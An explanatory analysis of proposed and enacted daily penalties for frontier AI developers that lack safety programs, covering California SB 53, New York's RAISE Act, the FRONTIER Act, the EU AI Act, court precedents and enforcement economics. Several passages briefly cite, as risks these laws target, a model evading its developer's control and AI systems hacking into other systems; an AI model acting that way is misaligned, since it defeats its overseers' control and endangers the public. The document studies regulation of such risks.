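# Daily Penalties for Missing Safety Programs at Frontier AI Developers

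## What a daily penalty for a missing safety program is

A daily penalty is a civil penalty that a government charges for each day a violation continues. American law has long used daily penalties against polluters and companies that disobey antitrust orders. Recent bills in Congress would extend them to developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models, at around $1 million a day. Under some of these bills, a company could owe the penalty for lacking a required safety program even if its models had harmed no one.

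Frontier developers are companies that train the general-purpose AI models requiring the most computation. The exact definition varies by law. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. For instance, a model might give expert help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. SB 53 lets developers design their own safeguards and has government check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer.

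### What a safety program contains

A safety program is the staff, procedures, tests and records that a developer uses to find and reduce severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes this program, though the law does not use the phrase "safety program".

Many developers had such documents before any law required them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set risk thresholds, which are capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, that would require the company to add protections. Nine policies say when or how often the company tests how close a model is to a threshold. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical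 parameters of a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy of it.

SB 53 requires incident response, although METR's nine common elements don't list it separately. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. In practice, this requires people on call, a way to detect problems, and the authority to restrict or withdraw a model quickly.

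The usual list ends with a responsible officer and an outside audit. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives and that Congress has not passed, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would report material departures from the company's framework and assess whether the company has given senior staff the responsibility and authority to carry it out.

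An auditor is useful here because a company can satisfy a documentation rule just by producing paperwork. A paper program meets the formal requirement but does little to reduce risk. A working safety program is one that the developer can show operates as described. The distinction comes from the prosecution of corporate crime. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the government has long asked whether a company has a mere "paper program" or one that it designed, implemented, reviewed and revised effectively. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority to function, and works in practice. A penalty for a missing program clearly applies to a developer that has no program. Whether it also applies to a developer with a paper program depends on how the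 law words the duty and on who checks compliance.

### One case under three rules

A hypothetical developer's framework promises an incident-response function, but the company does not staff it. For 200 days, nobody is on call or has the authority to withdraw a model, and no accident happens. Then an outside auditor reports the gap, and the company fills it.

Liability after harm requires a developer to pay compensation once damage has occurred and someone has traced it to the developer. Under that rule, the company owes nothing, because nobody has suffered a loss. If a model had caused $2 billion in damage on day 150, and a court had blamed the missing function, the company might have owed the full $2 billion, but it could not have lost more than it owned. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause is called judgment-proof, and the threat of liability deters it less than the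 size of the harm would suggest.

A per-violation fine is a civil penalty that the government charges once for a breach, however long it lasts. One example is the penalty clause of SB 53, section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code. It allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, and it does not mention days. If a court treats the 200-day gap as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million, the same as for a two-day gap.

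With a daily penalty of up to $1 million, the ceiling is $200 million.

| Rule | What triggers payment | Owed for 200 days without an accident | Added by day 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Damage traced to the developer | $0 | $0, unless an accident happens |
| Per-violation fine, up to $1 million | The breach | Up to $1 million | $0 |
| Daily penalty, up to $1 million a day | Each day of the breach | Up to $200 million | Up to $1 million |

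The last column matters most to a company deciding whether to act this month or next. Once the company has incurred a per-violation fine, waiting longer adds no further penalty and saves money. If the function would have cost $10 million a year, a company that went without it for 200 days kept about $5.5 million that it should have spent. Regulators call this sum the economic benefit of noncompliance, the money a firm saves or earns by delaying or avoiding a required expense. After a $1 million fine, the company is still about $4.5 million ahead.

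All these figures assume that someone discovers the violation. The detection rate is the chance per year that someone discovers an ongoing violation, and a company that expects to go unnoticed will discount any penalty accordingly. The law may also limit the look-back period, which is how far back from discovery the government can charge for days of violation. With a look-back period of 90 days, the invented developer's ceiling would fall from $200 million to $90 million.

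### "Each day constitutes a separate violation"

Statutes usually create a daily penalty with a single sentence. The FRONTIER Act says "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation." A breach that lasts 30 days therefore counts as 30 violations, each with its own maximum penalty.

American courts have had to decide when a daily penalty is fair. The leading case is *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975). In 1962 the Continental Baking Company settled an antitrust complaint by agreeing not to acquire other bakeries for ten years without permission. The government later accused it of breaking the agreement and asked for $1,000 for every day between the contract of acquisition and the filing of the lawsuit. The trial court instead charged a flat $5,000 for each of the two violations it found, reasoning that an acquisition is over once the deal is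 done. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that the violation continued for as long as the company kept what it had bought.

The Court found that in the violations Congress meant to count by the day, the harm to the public and the advantage to the violator continue and grow over time, and the violator could end these effects if it wanted to. A single fine for such a violation becomes what one senator, in the 1950 debate on the clause, called a "license" to break the law for $5,000. Where a violation lacks these features, the Court wrote, daily penalties would probably deter no better than a single penalty and would therefore be unfair.

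A missing incident-response function fits this description well. Each day without one, the company saves money and the public stays exposed, and the company can start hiring at any time. A past theft of model weights fits poorly because later spending can't recover the weights.

Counting days raises the statutory maximum, which is the most the government can charge, but it may not raise the assessed penalty, which is the sum that a court or agency imposes or a settlement fixes. The statutes in the bakery case set no minimum, so the trial judge could count every day and still choose a modest total, as the Supreme Court noted. A statutory minimum removes that freedom. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would fine developers that stay out of a federal testing program "not less than $1,000,000 per day" and sets no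 upper limit, so 200 days would cost at least $200 million. A law can also fix the daily amount. The FRONTIER Act would charge $10,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a registration statement on file, or exactly $2 million for 200 days.

Where the law sets only a maximum, the sum paid can be far lower. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats the two separately, and its penalty policies consider the seriousness of the violation, the violator's good faith, the economic benefit it gained and its ability to pay. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation v. Gwaltney of Smithfield*, a water-pollution case, the trial court counted 666 days of violation, for a maximum of $6.66 million, and assessed $1,285,322, or about 19 percent. The Supreme Court later vacated the judgment on a different question. In another water case, which the Environmental Law Reporter reproduces, the government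 calculated a maximum of roughly $108 million against a company called Sheyenne, conceded that this was not an appropriate sum, and asked for $336,000, or about 0.3 percent.

Two cases are no basis for a forecast, but they show how far below the maximum a penalty can fall. At Gwaltney's ratio of penalty to maximum, the hypothetical developer would pay about $39 million of a possible $200 million. At the ratio the government proposed for Sheyenne, it would pay around $620,000, which is less than the ceiling on the per-violation fine and far less than the $5.5 million it saved.

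### Penalties for past days and penalties after an order

The daily penalty described so far is retroactive. If the government discovers on day 200 that the safety program is missing, it charges the company for the days that have already passed. Other daily penalties start only after an authority orders the company to comply and it fails to. In European law, this is called a periodic penalty payment.

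Article 31 of the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms, lets the European Commission impose periodic penalty payments "in order to compel" a company to do specified things. The payments can reach 5 percent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, counted from a date the Commission sets in its decision. PYMNTS reports that when the Commission found Apple in breach of the act, it attached periodic payments that would apply only if Apple had not ended the infringement within 60 days. Article 132 of the EU's regulation on crypto-assets sets the rate at 3 percent of daily turnover and stops the payments after six months, when the authority must review the measure.

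American law has penalties of this kind too. In *Penfield Co. v. SEC* (1947), a dispute over documents that a company would not hand over, the Supreme Court explained that someone who faces a fine unless he produces the records by a certain day "has it in his power to avoid any penalty." Workplace-safety law applies a similar sequence to missing equipment. In a case in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), an inspector found that the boat builder Sea Sprite was spraying a highly flammable chemical without a booth fitted with sprinklers. In May 1986, the inspector issued a citation that gave the company six months to comply. Sea Sprite did not contest the citation, so it became a final order, and disobeying that order carried separate civil penalties.

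Under an order-first penalty, suppose the regulator learns of the invented developer's gap on day 200 and orders the company to fill it within 60 days. The company does so on day 259 and owes nothing. This kind of penalty gives a company a strong reason to obey once a regulator has caught it, but hardly any reason to build the function before then. It is easier to defend as fair, though, because the company knows exactly what it must do, and by when, before the penalty starts to accrue.

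A legislature can combine the two. When an EU member state fails to carry out certain legal duties, the Court of Justice can order it to pay a lump sum for the period up to the judgment and a daily payment for the period after it. The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions* (2025) set the base rates for its proposals to the Court at €1,150 a day for the lump sum and €3,440 a day for the daily payment, before adjusting for the country's capacity to pay. At those rates, a day of noncompliance before the judgment costs about a third as much as a day after it. The Commission's 2026 update raised the daily payment to €3,560. These rules and rates apply to governments, not companies.

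From here on, unless otherwise noted, "daily penalty" means a penalty that can be charged for days that have already passed, and "periodic penalty payment" means one that starts to accrue only after an order.

### The claim to be tested

The argument for fining a developer by the day has three steps: the penalty makes delay more expensive, the developer therefore funds its safety program sooner, and the program lowers the risk of severe harm. Each step could be true even if the next is false, and different evidence is relevant to each.

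Whether the penalty makes delay more expensive depends partly on the law, which sets the daily rate, the days that count and the maximum. According to economic theory, it also depends on the odds of detection. Case records from banking and technology show what companies have paid once their cases were resolved. AI companies' accounts show how large a penalty is relative to their finances, which matters because $1 million a day may deter one firm and be negligible to another.

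Theory can predict whether a developer would then fund the program sooner, but the best measurements come from outside AI, in observational studies of how polluting plants respond to penalties and experiments that vary inspections, audits or fines. The main worry is that a company facing a daily penalty might hire people to write a convincing framework instead of hiring engineers, since a program on paper is likely to be cheaper and quicker.

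Facts about penalties can't show whether a safety program lowers risk. The relevant evidence comes from evaluations of safety programs that governments have required in other industries, where researchers can compare injuries or other harms with and without the requirement. These comparisons require harms frequent enough to count. The catastrophes that SB 53 describes are far rarer than workplace injuries, so any estimate for frontier AI has to be extrapolated from industries where accidents are common.

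## What AI laws and bills penalize, and how they count

The frontier AI laws that American states have passed set penalties per violation. The bills that would set them per day are all still in Congress, though some would impose much the same duties as the state laws.

### State laws

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026, and is part of the state's Business and Professions Code. It penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

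The duty to comply with the framework is the one that covers a missing safety program, but what it requires depends on what the developer wrote. The law lists the topics a framework must address but sets no standard for how well it must address them. A court could more easily find that a company broke a promise to staff an on-call team than a promise to "respond appropriately" to incidents.

California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for them that September. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. Dropping the audits may matter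 as much as cutting the penalty, since an outside auditor is one of the few people likely to notice that an on-call team doesn't exist. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws that month, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

New York's maximum penalties fell by the same proportion. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that reduced the figures to $1 million and $3 million, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also allows up to $3 million for later violations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's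 comparison of state and federal proposals. Unlike SB 53, the Illinois bill requires large developers to undergo independent audits. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the comparison was written, and the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* counts Illinois among the states that have adopted such a framework.

A higher maximum fine for repeat violations partly addresses the worry that a company will pay the fine and keep breaking the law. A developer that paid $1 million in New York and still hired nobody could be fined up to $3 million more. But the state would have to bring and win a second case, and until it did, the company would save money by waiting.

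### Could California charge by the day?

SB 53 does not define "violation", so a court would have to decide whether the hypothetical developer's 200 days without an incident-response team are one violation or 200. California's attorney general could argue, as the government did in the Continental Baking case, that the breach continued every day. But the federal law in that case, unlike SB 53, set a daily penalty for a continuing failure to obey an order, so the justices had to decide only whether keeping an acquired bakery was that kind of failure.

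The omission looks deliberate, or at least hard to overcome. Legislatures have standard wording for daily penalties, and California's Water Code penalizes some polluters for each day of a violation. Legislators also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to satisfy opponents, yet a developer penalized the maximum each day would owe more than $10 million by the eleventh day. SB 53 also bases the amount on the severity of the violation, so a judge can penalize a long breach more than a short one while counting each as a single violation.

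Counting by promise or by document seems more plausible. California courts have interpreted similar "each violation" wording in the state's consumer-protection law by looking at the type of conduct and the number of victims. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state AI laws may allow several violations in a single day. Suppose the hypothetical developer released three models during its 200-day gap and each time falsely stated that it was following its framework. The attorney general could allege four violations, one for the gap and one for each statement, for a maximum of $4 million. SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum would rise with each additional false statement, but another month of delay would add nothing unless another document came due.

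### The EU AI Act

Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, more than most of the American texts would allow for a 200-day gap. The Commission's power to impose these fines took effect on August 2, 2026.

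The duty, as written, is also more demanding. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider could therefore follow its own document and still break the law if the document was inadequate.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, but it does not multiply the fine by the number of days. The article mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in a sentence about setting amounts, but it does not let the Commission impose one on a model provider. The Digital Markets Act has a separate article that gives the Commission the power to impose such payments. This paragraph describes the AI Act as adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments.

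### The bills that count days

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets the highest daily penalty, at least $1 million, but it penalizes failure to comply with a federal testing program, not the lack of a safety program. The U.S. Senate text requires a developer to take part in the testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over what the department requests, which may include code, training data and model weights. The developer may not deploy an advanced system until it complies. A developer with no incident-response team would owe nothing as long as it cooperated with the testers. The bill does not specify who would collect the money, or whether the fine is civil or criminal. The senators introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

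The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, comes closer to a daily penalty for a missing program. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so the maximum for a single continuing breach would exceed New York's $3 million on the fourth day. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft could be more lenient than the state laws because it clearly caps a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That could be true when a developer commits several separate breaches on the same day.

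In July the sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It keeps the draft's daily count but omits its protections for whistleblowers, who might otherwise be the first to report a missing program.

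The U.S. House of Representatives text places more duties on larger developers. Every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and hire an auditor each year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and the work behind it are good enough.

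The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the main penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day. On that reading, a developer with neither a framework nor an auditor could owe up to $2 million per day.

| Text | What it penalizes | Amount | Unit | Enforcer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework; missing or false documents; unreported incidents | Up to $1 million | Violation | State attorney general | In force |
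| New York RAISE Act | Similar failures | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Violation | State attorney general | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar failures, with an audit duty | Up to $3 million for later violations | Violation | State authorities | Adopted |
| EU AI Act | Breach of a model provider's duties, including risk mitigation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Infringement; duration affects the amount | European Commission | Fines possible since August 2026 |
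| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Staying out of federal testing | At least $1 million | Day | Not specified | Bill |
| Great American AI Act | Breach of framework, reporting and audit duties | Up to $1 million | Violation, each day | Federal and state attorneys general | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 | Breach of framework, reporting and audit duties | Up to $1 million | Violation, each day | Federal and participating state attorneys general | Bill |
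| FRONTIER Act, registration | Operating a frontier model without a current filing | $10,000 | Day | Federal and participating state attorneys general | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | Violation, each day | U.S. attorney general | Bill |

At the start of November, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish and implement a framework, so if the bill became law in early 2027, they could not be penalized for any day without one until early 2028.

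If passed, the bill would also displace much of the current state law in this area. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would then face the bill's daily penalty instead of state penalties.

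### What the FRONTIER Act would and would not penalize

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act penalizes any breach of that section, which requires developers to "implement" and "comply with" a framework. The hypothetical developer has written and published a framework but has not implemented it, so it can be penalized for every day it fails to do so. Under this Act, the daily penalty clearly applies to a program that exists only on paper as well as to a missing one.

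The bill holds a developer only to what its framework promises, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less. As a partial remedy, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. According to the sponsors' summary, frameworks must conform to these requirements. But the duty in section 4(a) doesn't mention them, and the penalty applies to violations of "this section". A developer whose framework fell short of the requirements could therefore argue that it had broken a rule made under section 3, which carries no penalty.

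Section 5 has a bigger gap. Suppose the developer is very large and has now staffed its on-call team, but its verification organization concludes that the team could not handle two incidents at once and recommends doubling it. The framework promised a team but did not specify its size. Under section 5(g), the developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verification organization then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion. The developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for missing one of its own deadlines.

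The section 5 penalty does not apply to a developer that meets every deadline and then hires nobody. Section 5(p) penalizes breaches of the subsections on hiring the verification organization, giving it access, responding to its reports, obtaining extra assessments when the government asks, and publishing the results. None of these subsections requires the developer to carry out a recommended correction.

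This was probably an oversight. Section 5(b) refers to "corrective action obligations under this section", but the section contains none. Section 3 directs the Under Secretary to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action". It also protects a verification organization from losing its license if it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to implement them, so the drafters evidently foresaw that a developer might ignore good advice. The penalty list has other oddities. It includes subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, and omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep records for five years.

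There are only narrow ways around the gap. A developer that never intended to hire anyone has made a material misrepresentation, which section 5 penalizes, but a company's intent is difficult to prove. If the verification organization finds that an earlier assurance is no longer accurate, it must file a supplemental report within seven days, and the developer must then send another written response. The Under Secretary could mandate corrections by regulation, but the penalty clause refers to subsections of the act and does not mention regulations. If the correction concerns something the framework already promises, section 4 applies and each day counts toward the penalty.

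As introduced, section 5 would heavily penalize the largest developers for late paperwork but not for leaving recommended corrections unfinished. Adding a subsection that requires developers to make those corrections, or an alternative the verification organization accepts, would fix this if the penalty list included the new subsection.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Defying the order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Unlike the retroactive penalties in sections 4 and 5, this one applies only after an order is issued. A person who willfully defies the order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation, with no daily count, so the civil penalty for a deliberate ten-day breach could be 100 times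 as large as the criminal fine.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill that would rely on the courts instead. Under the draft, as Lau and colleagues describe it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that creates a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates criticized the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and an Anthropic official said the company would reconsider the risk thresholds.

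### The White House accord and the enforcement record

On September 29, 2026, while these bills were pending, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing" that Trump called "morally binding". According to Lau and colleagues, the layers are internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to keep their systems from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.

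On paper, the accord includes much of a safety program, including the auditors that California's legislators dropped. But it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so it carries no penalty. Basu notes its vague reference to future "laws or regulations". A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might face a deceptive-marketing claim, but that claim would rest on ordinary consumer-protection law.

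Governments have so far relied on laws of that general kind to act against frontier developers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 as part of a consumer-protection investigation. It demanded marketing materials and documents on recent security incidents and safeguards. Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Lau and colleagues also report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills.

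No penalty under SB 53 appears to be on the public record after the law's first eleven months. That could mean that developers are complying, that nobody has looked hard, or that the attorney general is still building a case. Readers can't tell from the statute which explanation is right, how many investigators the government will assign, or how much it will accept in settlement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state will produce annual reports, starting in January 2027, that summarize the safety incidents and whistleblower complaints it has reviewed. Those reports won't include what developers have concealed from the authorities.

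### Constitutional objections

A developer facing a nine-figure daily penalty in the United States would almost certainly challenge it under the Constitution. The objection that has gained the most momentum recently is that the developer has a right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held six to three that the Seventh Amendment entitled a hedge-fund manager to a jury after the Securities and Exchange Commission used one of its own administrative judges to fine him $300,000 for fraud. Federal appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about how far the ruling extends to fines by the Federal Communications Commission, and the Supreme Court took up the question.

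The outcome matters little for the FRONTIER Act because, under the House text, no agency imposes the penalty. A federal or state attorney general must sue to collect it, and the developer can ask for a jury. SB 53 also requires a civil action, though the Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts. Even in a jury trial, a judge might set the amount. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a water-pollution case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to have a jury decide whether he broke the law, but that a judge could set the civil penalty.

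The Hawley-Blumenthal bill carries more legal risk because it doesn't specify whether its fine is civil. If courts treated it as criminal, *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) would apply. In that case, a gas company had stored mercury without a permit, an offense punishable by up to $50,000 a day. The trial judge, not the jury, had determined the number of days. The Supreme Court held that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. Prosecutors would then have to prove the length of the violation beyond a reasonable doubt, which is difficult if the violation is a gradual failure to cooperate.

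Fair notice is a stronger objection to some of these texts than to others. The Due Process Clause requires a law to tell people what it forbids, and the Supreme Court relied on that principle in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) when it threw out sanctions for broadcasts that predated a change in the agency's indecency policy. A California attorney general who sought $200 million under SB 53 would face this objection, because the penalty clause does not warn developers that violations are counted by the day. The FRONTIER Act gives that warning explicitly, and a developer can hardly claim that it did not understand a framework it wrote itself. The bill's vaguest standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable experts could disagree about that for any frontier model. But sections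 4 and 5 fine a developer for failing to hire someone to assess whether it meets the standard, or for failing to respond to the assessment, rather than for falling short of the standard itself. The lack of a duty to carry out corrections in section 5 therefore has a legal advantage, and a bill that added such a duty would have to describe the corrections precisely to keep it.

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveler failed to report that he was taking $357,144 in cash out of the country, and the government tried to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportionate to the offense, partly because the money was lawful and the only harm was that the government lacked information. Developers would say that a missing document or an unfilled post that has hurt nobody is similar. But the traveler's silence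 endangered no one, whereas a safety program exists because its absence may endanger many people. The Court also said that legislatures should be the first to judge how serious an offense is.

Daily penalties also raise the question of whether a court should compare the offense with one day's fine or with the total. Colorado's Supreme Court faced this in *Colorado Department of Labor and Employment v. Dami Hospitality* (2019). A motel had gone without workers' compensation insurance for several years, and the state's daily fines had reached more than $840,000. The court held that the Eighth Amendment protects companies, a question the U.S. Supreme Court has never decided, and that judges should test each day's fine separately. Courts outside Colorado need not follow the ruling, but the facts are unusually close to those of a missing safety program. Testing each day's fine separately favors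 the government, because a company that lets violations continue cannot use the accumulated total as a defense.

The most serious objection to penalties under emergency orders may come from *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had backed its railroad rates with penalties so heavy that no company would dare break the law to test it in court, and the Supreme Court held such penalties unconstitutional because they closed off judicial review. Sections 4 and 5 of the FRONTIER Act let a developer raise its defenses when the government sues, although the penalty may grow while it waits. Section 8 is stricter because a provisional order can last 45 days and, except on constitutional claims, no court may review it until the Secretary issues a final order. A developer that believed the order was mistaken and kept its model running for all 45 days would risk up to $450 million.

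The bill's defenders can point out that a developer that applies for an internal hearing within ten days gets a decision within 30 days of applying, and that the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. They can also argue that when a model may be about to cause mass casualties, it is reasonable to make the developer comply before contesting the order. That argument depends on the Secretary's judgment about what is imminent, because the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making any formal finding.

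## Theory: penalties before harm compared with liability after it

Economic models of enforcement start with a company that weighs what it gains by breaking a rule against what it expects to pay. They descend from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968 and treats an offense as a choice like any other. On this account, people offend when they expect to end up better off than if they had spent their time and money on something else. If Y is the income from the offense, f the fine, p the chance of having to pay it, and U the value the offender puts on a sum of money, the expected value of offending is

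pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

A company that neither likes nor dislikes risk complies when p × f is larger than Y.

The hypothetical developer saved about $5.5 million by leaving its incident-response function unstaffed for 200 days. A penalty of $1 million a day would total $200 million over that period, so staffing the function is cheaper if the company believes the chance of paying the full penalty is above 2.75 percent. The same rule covers liability after harm, where f is the compensation and p is the chance that an accident happens and a court holds the company liable for it.

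Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School compared regulation before harm with liability after it in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He considered four factors: whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct constraints. A required safety program enforced by a daily penalty is regulation in his sense, because the duty applies before any harm occurs.

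### Who knows more about the risk

If companies understand a danger better than the government does, it makes sense to let them choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm when those precautions fail. On this count, frontier AI looks like a good candidate for liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in technical knowledge between frontier developers and nearly everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic experts. Many of the outside specialists who test models used to work for the developers, and they depend on those companies for access.

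But liability also gives a developer a reason not to learn about the dangers of its own systems. If its tests reveal a danger, a plaintiff can later use the results to prove that the company knew, which may add punitive damages to the compensation. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI, because nobody yet understands the worst risks well and society relies on the developers to investigate them. A daily penalty for a missing testing program makes it expensive not to have one, but it can't make a developer test thoroughly.

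In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) models the possibility that the government knows something companies don't. Under liability, companies that underestimate a danger take too little care, because they respond to the risk as they see it. A required standard can correct this mistake. For AI, this might apply to biological weapons, since governments keep much of what they know about them secret. It applies less well to loss of control over a model, where the government doesn't obviously know more than companies do.

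### When the company can't pay

A person with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Frontier AI could raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

Suppose a full safety program costs $73 million a year, or $200,000 a day, and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by two in 10,000. The program then spares society an expected $200 million a year. But the developer has only $100 billion to lose, so the program reduces its own expected losses by only $20 million a year. If liability is its only reason to act, it will not fund the program.

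For the program to pay for itself, a daily penalty must add $53 million a year to the company's expected savings, or about $145,000 for each day without a program. A penalty of $1 million a day is enough if the company expects to pay at least 14.5 percent of it on average, after allowing for the chance of escaping notice and for settlements below the maximum. A penalty of $10,000 a day would not be enough even if the government collected every dollar.

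| What the company faces if it has no program | Expected yearly saving from having one | Saving minus the $73 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, with enough assets to pay $1 trillion | $200 million | +$127 million |
| Liability, with $100 billion to lose | $20 million | −$53 million |
| The same, plus an expected $100,000 a day | $56.5 million | −$16.5 million |
| The same, plus an expected $200,000 a day | $93 million | +$20 million |

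The penalty works here because the company can pay it. A full year at $1 million a day is $365 million, a small fraction of $100 billion, but most of a $1 trillion judgment would be uncollectible. With these figures, liability alone would be enough for a developer with at least $365 billion to lose. Google's parent company is worth far more than that, so the argument for the penalty is weaker for Google than for a younger company with fewer assets.

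The figures also assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that the shortfall in care is smaller under negligence, because a careful company escapes liability entirely. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe without the program is 0.1 percent and courts would accept the program as reasonable care. Having the program would then remove the company's whole expected loss of $100 million, and the company would invest in it even without a penalty.

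That result may not hold, because negligence liability normally requires that the missing precaution caused the harm. In this example, the program would have prevented only one catastrophe in five. If courts could tell which one, the company would owe nothing for the other four, and its saving would fall back to $20 million. Courts probably couldn't tell, so the true incentive is somewhere between the two figures.

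Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that has already caused a ruinous accident might take even larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. It may have years before a court rules, and little left to lose in that time.

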